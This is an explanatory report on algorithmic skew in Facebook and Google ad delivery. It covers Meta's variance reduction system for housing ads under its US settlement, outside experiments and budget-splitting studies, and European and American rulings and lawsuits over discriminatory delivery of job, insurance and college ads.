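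Meta's auction for housing ads now optimises for demographic balance as well as predicted responses, and people had to choose both goals. Meta acknowledges that the choice of baseline is still open to debate. It also lists practical limits: measurements are delayed, reducing one gap may conflict with reducing another, and an ad with few impressions gives the system few chances to correct its audience.

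### The targets and the official results

The settlement judges Meta by coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance at or below a threshold. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, they compare with Meta's later results as follows:

| Trait and variance threshold | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, May–August 2024 |
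|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for the broader group of ads with at least 300 impressions. Even the final targets allowed almost one ad in five to have a racial variance above 10%.

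The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the outside firm that reviews Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, Meta gives Guidehouse the total impressions for each group and ad, along with its own variance figures, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance and coverage. For May to August 2024, Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly.

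Guidehouse's review mainly confirms that Meta did the calculations correctly. Guidehouse did not have data on individual users from the period, so it tested Meta's procedure on a simulated dataset. It found that the results depended partly on how high a BISG probability had to be before someone was assigned a race, and that the noise added for privacy could sometimes increase coverage. It considered Meta's choices reasonable, and calculated that the problems it found in the real data were too small to affect whether Meta had met the targets.

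Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not tell the reviewer how strong the privacy noise was, although according to Guidehouse's report the compliance agreement defines those settings. The reviewer also received no information about what the VRS costs advertisers. The settlement entitled the reviewer to more, since it required Meta to supply any information needed to verify compliance and let the court settle disputes about it.

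The Justice Department presented the settlement as a new standard for addressing discrimination in machine learning. The department concluded that the VRS would "substantially reduce" the gaps in who sees housing ads, and noted that Meta's ad targeting and delivery had never before been under court oversight. Meta called the VRS a significant technological advance. In October 2023, the company extended it to job and credit ads in the United States and said that housing and job ads in Canada would follow that month (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

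Some ads would have met the thresholds without the VRS, so coverage alone does not measure its effect. Measuring that requires running the same ad twice, once with the system on and once with it off.

### An outside test with 36 pairs of ads

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues found a way to run the same ad with and without Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads and may reject unlabelled ones, but it seems to accept the housing label on ads for other things. The researchers therefore chose six ads unrelated to housing and ran each one with the housing label, which turns on the VRS, and without it.

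The researchers expected an ad for a hair product to go mainly to Black women and a golf ad mainly to white men. Of the other four ads, two were for universities, one was for insurance and one was for a financial product. The researchers tested each ad for race and for gender on three audiences, which gave 36 pairs of campaigns. Each campaign ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the average campaign received about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

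The VRS greatly reduced racial variance. In all 18 tests, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%.

The VRS had much less to correct for gender, because even without it the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests. The 2019 Facebook study also found little difference in the gender split between housing ads. Meta's high coverage for sex may therefore be due more to the ads than to the VRS.

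Two features of the design make these results less certain. The researchers showed the two versions of each ad to separate audiences so that the versions would not bid against each other, but the versions could then have faced different rival advertisers. They also inferred race from region and, to save money, did not repeat the tests with the regions reversed, so some of the racial gap in the unlabelled ads could reflect regional tastes.

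### An estimated baseline

The researchers could not see the eligible ratios that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads they ran with the VRS. The estimates were 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women.

This comparison is partly circular, because if the VRS had steered every ad towards the same wrong mix of people, the average would have moved too and the variance would still have looked small. The experiment is good evidence that the VRS made the audiences for six very different ads more alike, but it cannot show how close those audiences came to Meta's real baseline.

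The estimate has some independent support. Meta could not match every voter on the lists to an account, and the people it matched were about 43% Black and 45% men, very close to the estimated ratios. But those percentages are based on people, while Meta's baseline is based on impressions. The test also compared only two of the four racial groups that Meta uses.

### Job and credit labels

The researchers also ran the hair-product ad with the employment and credit labels. All the figures below come from three audiences:

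| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for the employment and credit versions stayed above 10%, measured against the estimated baseline of 42%. The settlement's targets apply only to housing, so Meta had no legal duty to meet them for these ads. The test used only one product, which was neither a job nor a loan, but it gives reason to doubt that job seekers get the same protection as people looking for a home.

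The comparison also strengthens the main experiment. Besides turning on the VRS for ads labelled as housing, Meta says it removes sensitive information from the models that deliver them. Meta says it also removes this information for job and credit ads, so if the removal had caused the improvement, the employment and credit labels should have produced it too. A more likely explanation is that the VRS adjusts bids more strongly for housing ads.

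The hair-product ad reached fewer Black users and fewer women when it had the housing label. The VRS pushes delivery towards the baseline from either direction, so it would also reduce the Black audience for a housing ad that appealed mainly to Black users. The baseline reflects the idea that fairness means showing an ad to each group in proportion to its use of the platform. Someone who wanted to make up for past exclusion might choose a different baseline.

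### The cost of a more balanced audience

Turning on the VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and increased the cost per person reached by 12.02%. For example, a $20 campaign that would have reached 1,000 people would reach about 900, and reaching 1,000 would cost about $22.

Some extra cost is to be expected, because Meta's auction normally favours the cheapest likely clicks and the VRS makes it give up some of those to show ads to people who are more expensive to reach or less likely to click. However, the evaluation used short campaigns, and the researchers picked several of the ads because they expected them to be skewed. An ordinary apartment ad might need less correction and lose fewer viewers. The effect also varied in size, and a minority of pairs lost no reach.

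Meta decides who pays for reducing skew, and Imana and colleagues suggest that it could share the cost with advertisers by changing how it prices these ads. They also argue that much of the cost is avoidable, because dividing the budget equally between groups reached more people in their tests.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Suppose an ad would normally have 600 impressions among white users and 400 among Black users, and the eligible ratio is 50% each. The VRS could bring the variance to zero in either of these ways:

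| | White users | Black users | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the VRS | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Moving impressions between groups | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Levelling down | 400 | 400 | 0% |

The settlement's targets do not limit how far an ad's total impressions may fall, so Meta can meet them either by showing the ad more to the underrepresented group or by showing it less to the overrepresented one. Imana and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which fairness rules for ad delivery risked this second outcome, known as levelling down, unless the rules also kept the total from dropping. They recommend that Meta add this kind of limit.

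They also looked for the effect in six pairs of hair-product campaigns. In four pairs, the ads reached fewer people in both groups being compared when the VRS was on. In a fifth, reach fell by a substantial number of people in one group and did not rise by as many in the other.

Three of those four pairs compared men with women. The researchers later found that they had miscalculated the VRS's effect on reach and cost for men in the first published version. They corrected the figures and the text, and reported that their conclusions had not changed. The counts here come from the corrected version. Six small pairs for one product can show that levelling down happens, but they are too few to show how often it happens.

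A drop in one ad's reach does not necessarily mean that people see fewer housing ads, because the ad that replaces it may be for another home. The evaluation did not measure how many housing ads each user saw in total. The individual landlord still reaches fewer people, though, and anyone who would have wanted that particular apartment but isn't shown the ad also loses out.

### Counting impressions instead of people

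The settlement counts impressions rather than people, which creates another loophole. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal numbers of impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50% each, the variance is zero, although the ad has reached 100 times as many men as women.

Meta would be unlikely to run a campaign that lopsided, and Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta met its targets by repeating ads to the same people. But smaller differences between impressions and reach do occur, as with the science careers ad. Meta already reports reach to advertisers, so a future settlement could use reach instead of impressions. Reach would also fit the law's purpose better, since seeing the same apartment ad a tenth time gives someone little new opportunity.

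### Leaving out the largest campaigns

Every ad counts equally toward coverage, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could meet its targets even if the largest campaigns all missed the thresholds.

To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. They used political ads because Meta publishes spending and impression data for them. The final target for race allows 19% of ads to have a variance above 10%. In the sample, the largest 19% of ads held 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% for a random 19% of ads. The target also allows 39% of ads to exceed a stricter 5% threshold, and the largest 39% held 90.3% of impressions.

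Housing ads may be less concentrated than political ones, although the researchers say other data from Meta suggest a similar pattern. The calculation gives only the maximum that Meta could leave out, which may be more than it did leave out.

There are some reasons to doubt that Meta used this loophole. The Justice Department said the VRS would operate on all housing ads, so Meta could not openly exempt large ones. Large campaigns should also be easier to correct, because they give the system more chances to adjust its bids. Guidehouse's figures fit this. Coverage for race at the 10% threshold was 85.5% among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, but 83.8% when ads with as few as 300 were included.

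However, a cut-off of 1,000 impressions gives little information about campaigns with a million. Guidehouse had impression counts for every ad and could have reported coverage by campaign size. Imana and colleagues recommend this, along with separate targets for large and small campaigns. These measures would close the loophole without requiring changes to the VRS.

### The end of scheduled oversight

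Oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and there is no clear public evidence that the parties extended it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the court docket in November 2025, when the latest entry was the January 2023 agreement on targets. As of January 2026, the Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* had not changed for a year. The latest of the five Guidehouse reports on the department's case page covers the period up to August 2024.

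It is also unclear whether the VRS is still running. As of July 2026, Meta had not announced an end to it on its public page about the system, where the latest update was from December 2023. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, does not mention the VRS, though it still requires advertisers to label housing, job and financial ads and bars them from targeting these ads by gender or ZIP code.

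The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's housing ads, but unless the parties extended the settlement, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the coverage targets or report results to an outside reviewer. Meta could keep the VRS but adjust bids less strongly, as it already seems to do for job and credit ads, and advertisers could not directly tell. Researchers could check by rerunning the hair-product ad with and without the housing label. If both versions reached about the same mix of people, the VRS would probably be off or much weaker.

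## Advertisers who split their budget to reach groups equally

Advertisers can try to correct a skewed audience themselves by replacing one campaign with several, each aimed at a single group and given its own budget. The platform still looks for the cheapest responses within each campaign, but it can no longer move money from women to men when men cost less to reach.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. Suppose a thousand impressions cost $6 among women and $4 among men. Spending $150 on each group buys 25,000 impressions among women and 37,500 among men. To reach both groups equally with the same $300, the advertiser would have to spend $180 on women and $120 on men, which buys 30,000 impressions in each group. Prices also change, so someone has to keep checking them and adjusting the split.

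### Where platforms forbid it

Splitting a budget by sex requires targeting by sex, and platforms ban that for the ads where a skew is most likely to break the law. Google's *Update to Personalized advertising policies* (2020) stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit in the United States and Canada from targeting by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. They can still target by household income, according to Google's *FAQs related to the update to the Personalized advertising policy*. Meta has similar rules, and an earlier Facebook rule blocked Lambrecht and Tucker from running separate careers campaigns for men and women.

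These bans are meant to stop employers from hiding jobs from women. They also stop employers who find that mostly men see their ads and want to reach more women. A platform cannot easily tell the two kinds of employer apart, since both would set up a campaign that excludes one sex. The bans don't cover ads for public services, and most real-world tests of splitting have used those ads.

### Finding the right people

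Splitting a budget between groups works only if the advertiser can identify who belongs to each group. For *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020) ran Facebook ads inviting people in two North Carolina cities, Durham and Greensboro, to vote on local projects. In Durham, where 37% of the population is African American, they aimed one campaign at users whom Facebook had linked to African American culture. African Americans gave only 21% of the survey responses from voters this campaign brought in, so even spending the whole budget on it would have left the group underrepresented. A campaign open to everyone produced more African American votes per dollar.

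Uploading names from the voter register raised the share to about 70% in both cities. To reach people who weren't registered, the team also asked Facebook to find Durham users who resembled the African American voters on the uploaded list, but the share was again only 21%.

Smaller campaigns also cost more per vote, which makes it expensive to split by race, age and sex at once. In a simulation based on the Greensboro data, four campaigns could give 11 of 12 combinations of these traits at least their full share of votes, for about $34 a vote. Lowering the target to 70% of a full share allowed all 12 combinations to meet it, for about $25 a vote.

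### A state agency's ads for small businesses

Corpus and Koenecke tested a budget split on Google Search with a US state agency that was advertising a website for entrepreneurs. The site offered grants, support and tax information. Women own only 39% of American businesses, and the agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally to avoid widening the gap.

From April to November 2024, the agency's contractor ran two campaigns with the same ads and keywords, each with an average budget of $65 a day. It set Google to maximise clicks in one campaign and conversions in the other. A conversion was a second click, on a useful link within the website. Among viewers whose gender Google had labelled, men received 55.0% of impressions in the clicks campaign and 48.6% in the conversions campaign. Over 31 weeks, the clicks campaign consistently favoured men, while the gender balance in the conversions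 campaign fluctuated.

Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, which could have led Google's system to favour them, and women were slightly more likely to convert in the second. The two campaigns differed by more than six percentage points, although only their bidding goals were different.

### People without a gender label

A simple split into men and women leaves out everyone whose gender Google lists as "unknown". This group may be large on a search engine, because people often search without logging in. People in it are also more likely to be poor, so an agency offering public support has good reason to include them.

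Google doesn't let advertisers target unlabelled users on their own, but advertisers can include them with either men or women. Corpus and Koenecke therefore used four campaigns in two alternating cycles:

| Cycle | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A | Women | Men and unlabelled users |
| B | Men | Women and unlabelled users |

They ran this design for six weeks in January and February 2025, for both bidding goals. They varied the days and hours of each cycle so that the agency's campaigns would not bid against each other, and put half the budget into the campaigns for each gender. The table shows men's share of labelled impressions, with 99% confidence intervals:

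| Bidding goal | Original campaign | One gender plus unlabelled users | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) |
| Conversions | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) |

For the clicks campaign, the version with unlabelled users seems less of a middle ground than Corpus and Koenecke say. The change of 0.3 points is well within the margin of error, and at the scale of the original campaign it would mean about 400 more women seeing the ad, compared with more than 4,000 under the one-gender version. Spending changed more. Men's share fell from 56.3% to 53.2% with unlabelled users and to 49.9% without them. The agency could not control how much of the "women and unlabelled users" budget Google spent on women.

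For conversions, including unlabelled users brought the audience close to an even gender split, while the one-gender campaigns turned a slight skew towards women into a skew towards men. These are all before-and-after comparisons, so seasonal differences could explain some of the changes. The new campaigns were also short, and Google's system needs time to learn how to run a new campaign.

The original campaigns cost the least per thousand impressions, the mixed campaigns cost more, and the one-gender campaigns cost the most. In the one-gender campaigns, reaching women cost more than reaching men, but including unlabelled users substantially narrowed the difference. For the one-gender campaigns with clicks as the goal, the shares of spending and impressions imply that women cost about 10% more per impression. The agency would have needed to spend about 52% of the budget for those campaigns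 on women to get equal impressions.

### The split against Meta's own system

Splitting the budget looks cheaper than using Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). Imana and colleagues budgeted $20 for one campaign with the VRS, aimed at Black and white men and women, and another $20 divided equally between four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They made 36 such comparisons, using the same six ads as in their main test of the VRS.

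In the vast majority of comparisons, the split reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women. The budgets were equal, so it also cost less per person reached. Imana and colleagues do not report the average gain. They found that the VRS raised costs by 12% compared with running an ad without it, but that doesn't show how much cheaper the split was.

They also don't report how balanced the split campaigns' audiences were, and they caution that equal budgets don't necessarily produce equal impressions. Some of the VRS's extra cost may therefore have paid for better balance. Still, the test is good evidence that Meta could reach more people for the same money.

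Meta's targeting rules prevent a landlord from copying this method. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could use the race estimates it makes for the VRS to split budgets for advertisers, as its automated tools already do for other purposes.

### Food benefits in San Diego

It is easier to judge what advertisers give up to reach groups equally when the outcome measured is completed applications instead of clicks. In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) studied GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for food benefits. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of sign-ups from the service's Google ads.

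In autumn 2020, the researchers ran separate campaigns in English and Spanish. When they asked Google to maximise sign-ups, each sign-up cost 3.8 times as much in the Spanish campaign as in the English one. When they set a target price per sign-up, Spanish sign-ups cost 1.4 times as much. The difference might be because fewer people searched in Spanish, but the researchers could not confirm this.

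From the first test, they estimated how many people would sign up each day under different divisions of the same budget. The third row below applies their method to the 23% benchmark:

| Budget for Spanish ads | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| About 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

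Matching the benchmark would add four Spanish speakers a day and lose twelve English speakers, reducing total sign-ups by about a fifth.

Koenecke and colleagues then asked 1,532 American Democrats and Republicans to choose between pairs of options like these. After weighting the answers to match the US population, they estimated that 26% to 27% of Democrats and 46% to 48% of Republicans favoured the option with the most sign-ups over all the others. The ranges cover two versions of the survey, and reaching Spanish speakers cost more in one than in the other.

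Support was weaker for a fully proportional share. When asked to choose between that and the most sign-ups, 31% to 37% of Democrats and 49% to 58% of Republicans chose the most sign-ups. Most people in both parties also preferred helping three or six English speakers, depending on the version of the question, to helping one Spanish speaker. The estimates in the table imply a ratio of about three to one.

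Koenecke and colleagues argue that the question about individuals is a poor guide to policy because it doesn't allow a compromise. That is reasonable, but the answers suggest that support for equal reach depends on how researchers describe the choice. The survey was in English, and some respondents may have picked what they thought the researchers wanted. After the study, GetCalFresh changed its budget so that Spanish speakers would make up roughly the same share of sign-ups as of people in poverty.

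### Whether equal reach wastes money

If one group is less interested in an ad, showing it equally to everyone produces fewer responses per dollar. Better predictions don't solve this problem, as Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, point out. Suppose an audience contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 60 men and 20 women would click on an ad. The advertiser has $80, each view costs $1, and the platform knows exactly who would click:

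| Rule | Men shown the ad | Women shown the ad | Clicks | Clicks per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most clicks | 60 | 20 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Equal delivery | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.75 |

Equal delivery loses a quarter of the clicks. Twenty interested men miss the ad, and 20 women who don't want it see it.

One reply is that fairness can mean equality of opportunity rather than equal delivery. Under this standard, the same share of interested people in each group should see the ad. The first rule meets it because every interested person sees the ad, but equal delivery fails because it reaches all the interested women and only two-thirds of the interested men.

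Baumann and colleagues simulated an ad platform to compare the costs of such standards. When women's average chance of clicking was about a tenth of men's, equal delivery reduced the value the platform gained from the auctions by 4%, while equality of opportunity barely reduced it. But outside a simulation, nobody knows who would have clicked on an ad they never saw, so equality of opportunity is hard to enforce.

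Clicks may also be the wrong measure. Men clicked more often on the state agency's ads, but women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website. Baumann and colleagues add that people who don't see opportunities in a field are less likely to look for work there. A group's low response rate may therefore partly reflect what its members have been shown before.

*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* reports that, in tests on Yahoo auction data, each advertiser could reach different types of users evenly with only a minor loss of revenue to the platform. This doesn't show that advertisers would lose little, and losing a fifth of the sign-ups for food benefits is serious.

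### Choosing a comparison group and who pays

Whether the agency's clicks campaign reached too few women depends on the comparison group. Women received 45% of the labelled impressions. They make up 50% of the state's population, 39% of American business owners and, as estimated by the analytics company SimilarWeb, 42% of Google users. The agency compared against the state's population because it didn't want its ads to reinforce the existing gap in business ownership. Someone who wanted the ads to match current owners could have concluded from the same figures that men were underrepresented.

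Because of the correction, the state agency paid more per impression, and some English speakers in San Diego who would have signed up for food benefits did not see the ad. Baumann and colleagues found that a rule against reducing an ad's total impressions would move the cost of the correction to the platform, although the platform might then charge advertisers more.

Advertisers with little money may not be able to choose equal reach. Google gives free advertising to non-profits but limits their bids to $2 per click, which can prevent them from reaching the more expensive groups. Corpus and Koenecke recommend removing the limit.

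## Rulings and lawsuits over Facebook's ad delivery

People who are never shown an ad usually don't know what they missed, so campaign groups and lawyers have challenged Facebook's ad delivery on their behalf. In the Netherlands and France, equality bodies have ruled that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminates by sex. In the United States, courts have let lawsuits over insurance and college ads go ahead.

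### Test ads in six countries

The Dutch and French complaints relied on test ads that Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, ran on Facebook in 2023. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads* (2023) reports that the group posted nine ads in the Netherlands between 22 March and 23 April, each with gender-neutral content and a link to a real vacancy on the recruitment site Indeed. Global Witness asked Facebook only to show the ads to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, as it explains in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). Facebook then picked the people it thought most likely to click.

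The table shows approximately what share of the people who saw each ad were women. The British figures come from an earlier test by Global Witness, and the six-country figures come from the group's 2023 announcement, which Ekklesia published.

| Job | UK, 2021 | France, 2023 | Six countries, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Nursery nurse or preschool teacher | 95% | 93% | 79% |
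| Pilot | 25% | 25% | – |
| Psychologist | 77% | 88% | – |

In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist job were women, and 79% of those who saw one for a chef job were men. The pattern did not hold everywhere. Duffy and Dotto (2023), in *Facebook faces new allegations of gender discrimination*, report that women made up only 39% of the audience for a psychologist ad in India but 45% of the audience for a pilot ad in South Africa.

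Heavy bidding for women by other advertisers cannot explain these results, because it would have pushed every ad towards men, and the preschool ads went overwhelmingly to women. But Global Witness did not match the jobs by qualification, whereas Imana and colleagues had done so with their two delivery-driver jobs. More men than women are trained mechanics, and men may also be more likely to click on an ad for a mechanic's job. Global Witness had asked Facebook to find people likely to click. The French and Dutch ads ran in two-day periods spread over several weeks, so the people online and the competing ads also varied, though that is unlikely to have produced such wide gaps.

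The test is therefore good evidence that Facebook delivered these ads very unequally, but much weaker evidence of the cause. It also cannot show how many qualified women missed a job they wanted. How much this matters in law depends on which side has to provide the missing evidence.

### The Dutch opinion

Meta Platforms Ireland is the Meta subsidiary that manages Facebook's ads in Europe. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether the subsidiary discriminated indirectly by gender and age when it showed job ads to Dutch users. The Institute answered on 18 February 2025, in opinion 2025-17.

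Meta was not the employer in any of these ads, so the Institute first had to decide whether equal treatment law applied to what the company did. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, reports that the Institute classed offering job ads on Facebook as a service. Anyone who provides a service in the Netherlands must do so without unlawful gender discrimination, even if someone else does the hiring.

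The complainants had to present facts that suggested indirect discrimination, but did not have to prove how Facebook's algorithm worked. The Institute accepted that Global Witness's results met this standard. This created a presumption against Meta, which then had to show that its system did not discriminate unlawfully. Meta, unlike Global Witness, had the data to show what caused the gaps. The weaknesses of Global Witness's test therefore hurt the complainants less than if they had carried the whole burden of proof.

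Meta did not rebut the presumption. It acknowledged that its algorithm could use gender as a data point, and the Institute found that the company had not refuted the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The algorithm learns from clicks, so it can reinforce stereotypes if nobody checks what it has learned. The Institute concluded that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found, and that the company had not shown it was doing so. Under this reasoning, a platform can break the law by neglecting this duty, even if it does not intend to keep women away from any job.

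The Institute ruled on the complaint despite Meta's objection that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over the company. Meta made this argument throughout the case, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann.

The age claim failed. Bannor said that some age groups had seen the ads more than others, but that the Institute had not found age discrimination. She gave no reason. This may be because the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act does not cover age, and a separate law against age discrimination covers work and training but not services in general. Classifying job ads as a service may therefore have caused the age claim to fail, even if it helped the gender claim.

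### The French decision

Global Witness and two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, brought the French complaint to the Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints. On 10 October 2025, the Défenseur ruled that Meta's system treated Facebook users differently because of their gender when it showed them job ads, and called this indirect discrimination based on sex. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the Défenseur recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory and gave Meta Ireland and Facebook France three months to tell it what they had done. Meta replied in November, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

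Calling this indirect discrimination is a little odd, since treating people differently because of their sex usually counts as direct discrimination. The label makes more sense if the practice is the general rule of showing each ad to the people most likely to click on it. That rule applies to everyone, although Facebook may partly use gender to apply it. The label can help Meta, because a company can try to justify indirect discrimination, while European law allows very few excuses for direct discrimination.

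### What the decisions can make Meta do

Neither decision can force Meta to change anything. The Dutch Institute's opinion is not legally binding, although HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* says the Institute "ordered" the company to change its algorithm. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that judges would have to consider the opinion if someone took Meta to court in the Netherlands. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer she interviewed, said it could also lead the country's data protection regulator to fine Meta or order changes to specific algorithms. The campaigners had also filed complaints with the data protection authorities in both countries.

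The Défenseur's powers are similar. It mediates, makes recommendations and gives courts its view of a case. In 2025 it issued 100 decisions with recommendations and 120 with observations for courts, according to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). Its ruling on Meta could therefore significantly influence a French court, but only if someone sued the company.

The French deadline passed in January 2026, and there is no clear public sign that Meta has changed how it delivers job ads in either country. Bannor mentioned no change in her October 2026 interview. Meta usually answers these complaints by saying that it does not let employers target job ads by gender. That rule applies in more than 40 European countries and territories, but it was already in force when Global Witness ran its 2023 ads. Meta has announced its system for reducing skew only for the United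 States and Canada.

### A federal charge over truck-driving jobs

Real Women in Trucking, an organisation of women truckers, filed a similar complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in December 2022. It accused Meta of breaking federal employment law by steering job ads away from women and older people. The law firm Gupta Wessler describes one example in which women made up 54% of Facebook users interested in job hunting but 6% of the people who saw an ad for a truck driver. For people aged 55 and over, the shares were 28% and 11%.

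That group is a better comparison than all Facebook users because it leaves out people who aren't looking for work, but it still includes many who would never consider driving a truck.

The charge cites more than 75 job ads, according to AARP (2023), an organisation for older Americans whose foundation joined the case. In 2019, the EEOC found that employers break the law when they steer Facebook job ads away from protected groups. The complainants asked the agency to hold Meta to the same rule. The agency does not publish such filings. The charge was still pending in December 2023, and no outcome seems to have become public since.

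### Insurance ads and platform immunity

American claims against platforms also face Section 230, part of a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, for instance, the neighbour can generally sue the user but not Facebook. Meta argues that ads are also other people's content, and that choosing who sees them is therefore part of publishing.

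In 2020 Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Californian without life insurance, sued Facebook on behalf of women and older people who had missed insurance ads. One company's life insurance ad had gone only to people aged 25 to 45, and another's only to men aged 30 to 49. A trial court dismissed the case, but the California Court of Appeal revived it on 21 September 2023 in *Samantha Liapes et al. v. Facebook, Inc.*

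Liapes had sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which requires businesses to treat customers equally. The Act covers only intentional discrimination, not disparate impact. Facebook said its tools were neutral. The judges disagreed, because Liapes alleged that the tools used age and gender openly:

- Facebook required advertisers to set an age range and gender for each ad, although the default was all adults.
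- It used age and gender to build "lookalike" audiences.
- Its delivery algorithm relied heavily on both traits, even when an advertiser had asked to reach everyone.

On this view, a company that deliberately builds a system to treat people differently by gender has the necessary intent, even if it isn't hostile towards women and only wants to sell more ads. The court explained that a business may offer a discount to anyone who brings a coupon, since any customer could do that, but may not offer one only to women. It also accepted unequal results as supporting evidence of intent, and quoted a study whose wording matches that of *Discrimination through optimization*.

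On Section 230, the court compared Facebook with Roommates.com, a website for finding flatmates. That site had required users to state preferences about a tenant's gender, sexual orientation and family status, then used the answers to decide which listings people saw. A federal court had denied the site immunity because it helped develop the unlawful content. The California judges saw little difference in Facebook's case, because Facebook made users give their age and gender, and its algorithm allegedly used those details to decide who received an ad.

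At this early stage, the judges had to assume that Liapes's factual claims were true. They did not decide whether Facebook's algorithm relies heavily on gender, and they said the company would have a chance to present its own evidence.

The law professor Eric Goldman strongly criticised the ruling in his blog post *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023). He argues that the court ignored the difference between publishing ads and selling goods, and that its reasoning would threaten every ad network. He also points out that life insurers routinely charge different prices by age and gender. This is a fair objection for insurance, where an offer meant for a 30-year-old may be useless to someone of 60, but it is weaker for jobs, because an employer cannot lawfully pay women less for the same work. In November 2023 the trade group NetChoice urged the California Supreme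 Court to review the ruling, according to Communications Litigation Today (2023).

Meta's growing role in making ads may weaken its immunity further. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes a lawsuit over fraudulent ads, in which the court reasoned that Meta loses protection if it was sufficiently involved in creating them. The court let claims of negligence and aiding fraud proceed, but not the plaintiffs' claim under the Unruh Act.

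### College ads in Washington

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in February 2025. It alleged that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users, much as Imana and colleagues had found in their education audit. According to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, the case is the first to challenge Meta over discrimination in education ads and one of the few to deal only with ad delivery.

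Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court let the whole suit proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* of 24 July 2025. Local human rights law covers any business that provides a service to people in the District, even if it has no premises there. The centre argued that personalised ads are such a service, and that Black users do not receive it on equal terms. Williams called this an "archetypal" allegation under the law.

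Unlike the Unruh Act, the local law also covers disparate impact. The claimant has to connect a specific practice to the disparity, not just show unequal results. The centre identified the delivery algorithm, and Williams accepted that as enough at this stage. To win, the centre will need evidence that the algorithm causes the gap, rather than the colleges' own targeting and pictures. Paired ads with neutral pictures, like those in the education audit, are well suited to providing that evidence.

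The centre's second claim, under consumer law, alleges that Meta promises users relevant and valuable ads without telling them that race affects which college ads they see. The centre does not have to prove that Meta's statements misled anyone, but it would still have to prove that race affects delivery. That is harder than proving the role of gender in the Dutch case, where Meta conceded that gender could be part of the algorithm.

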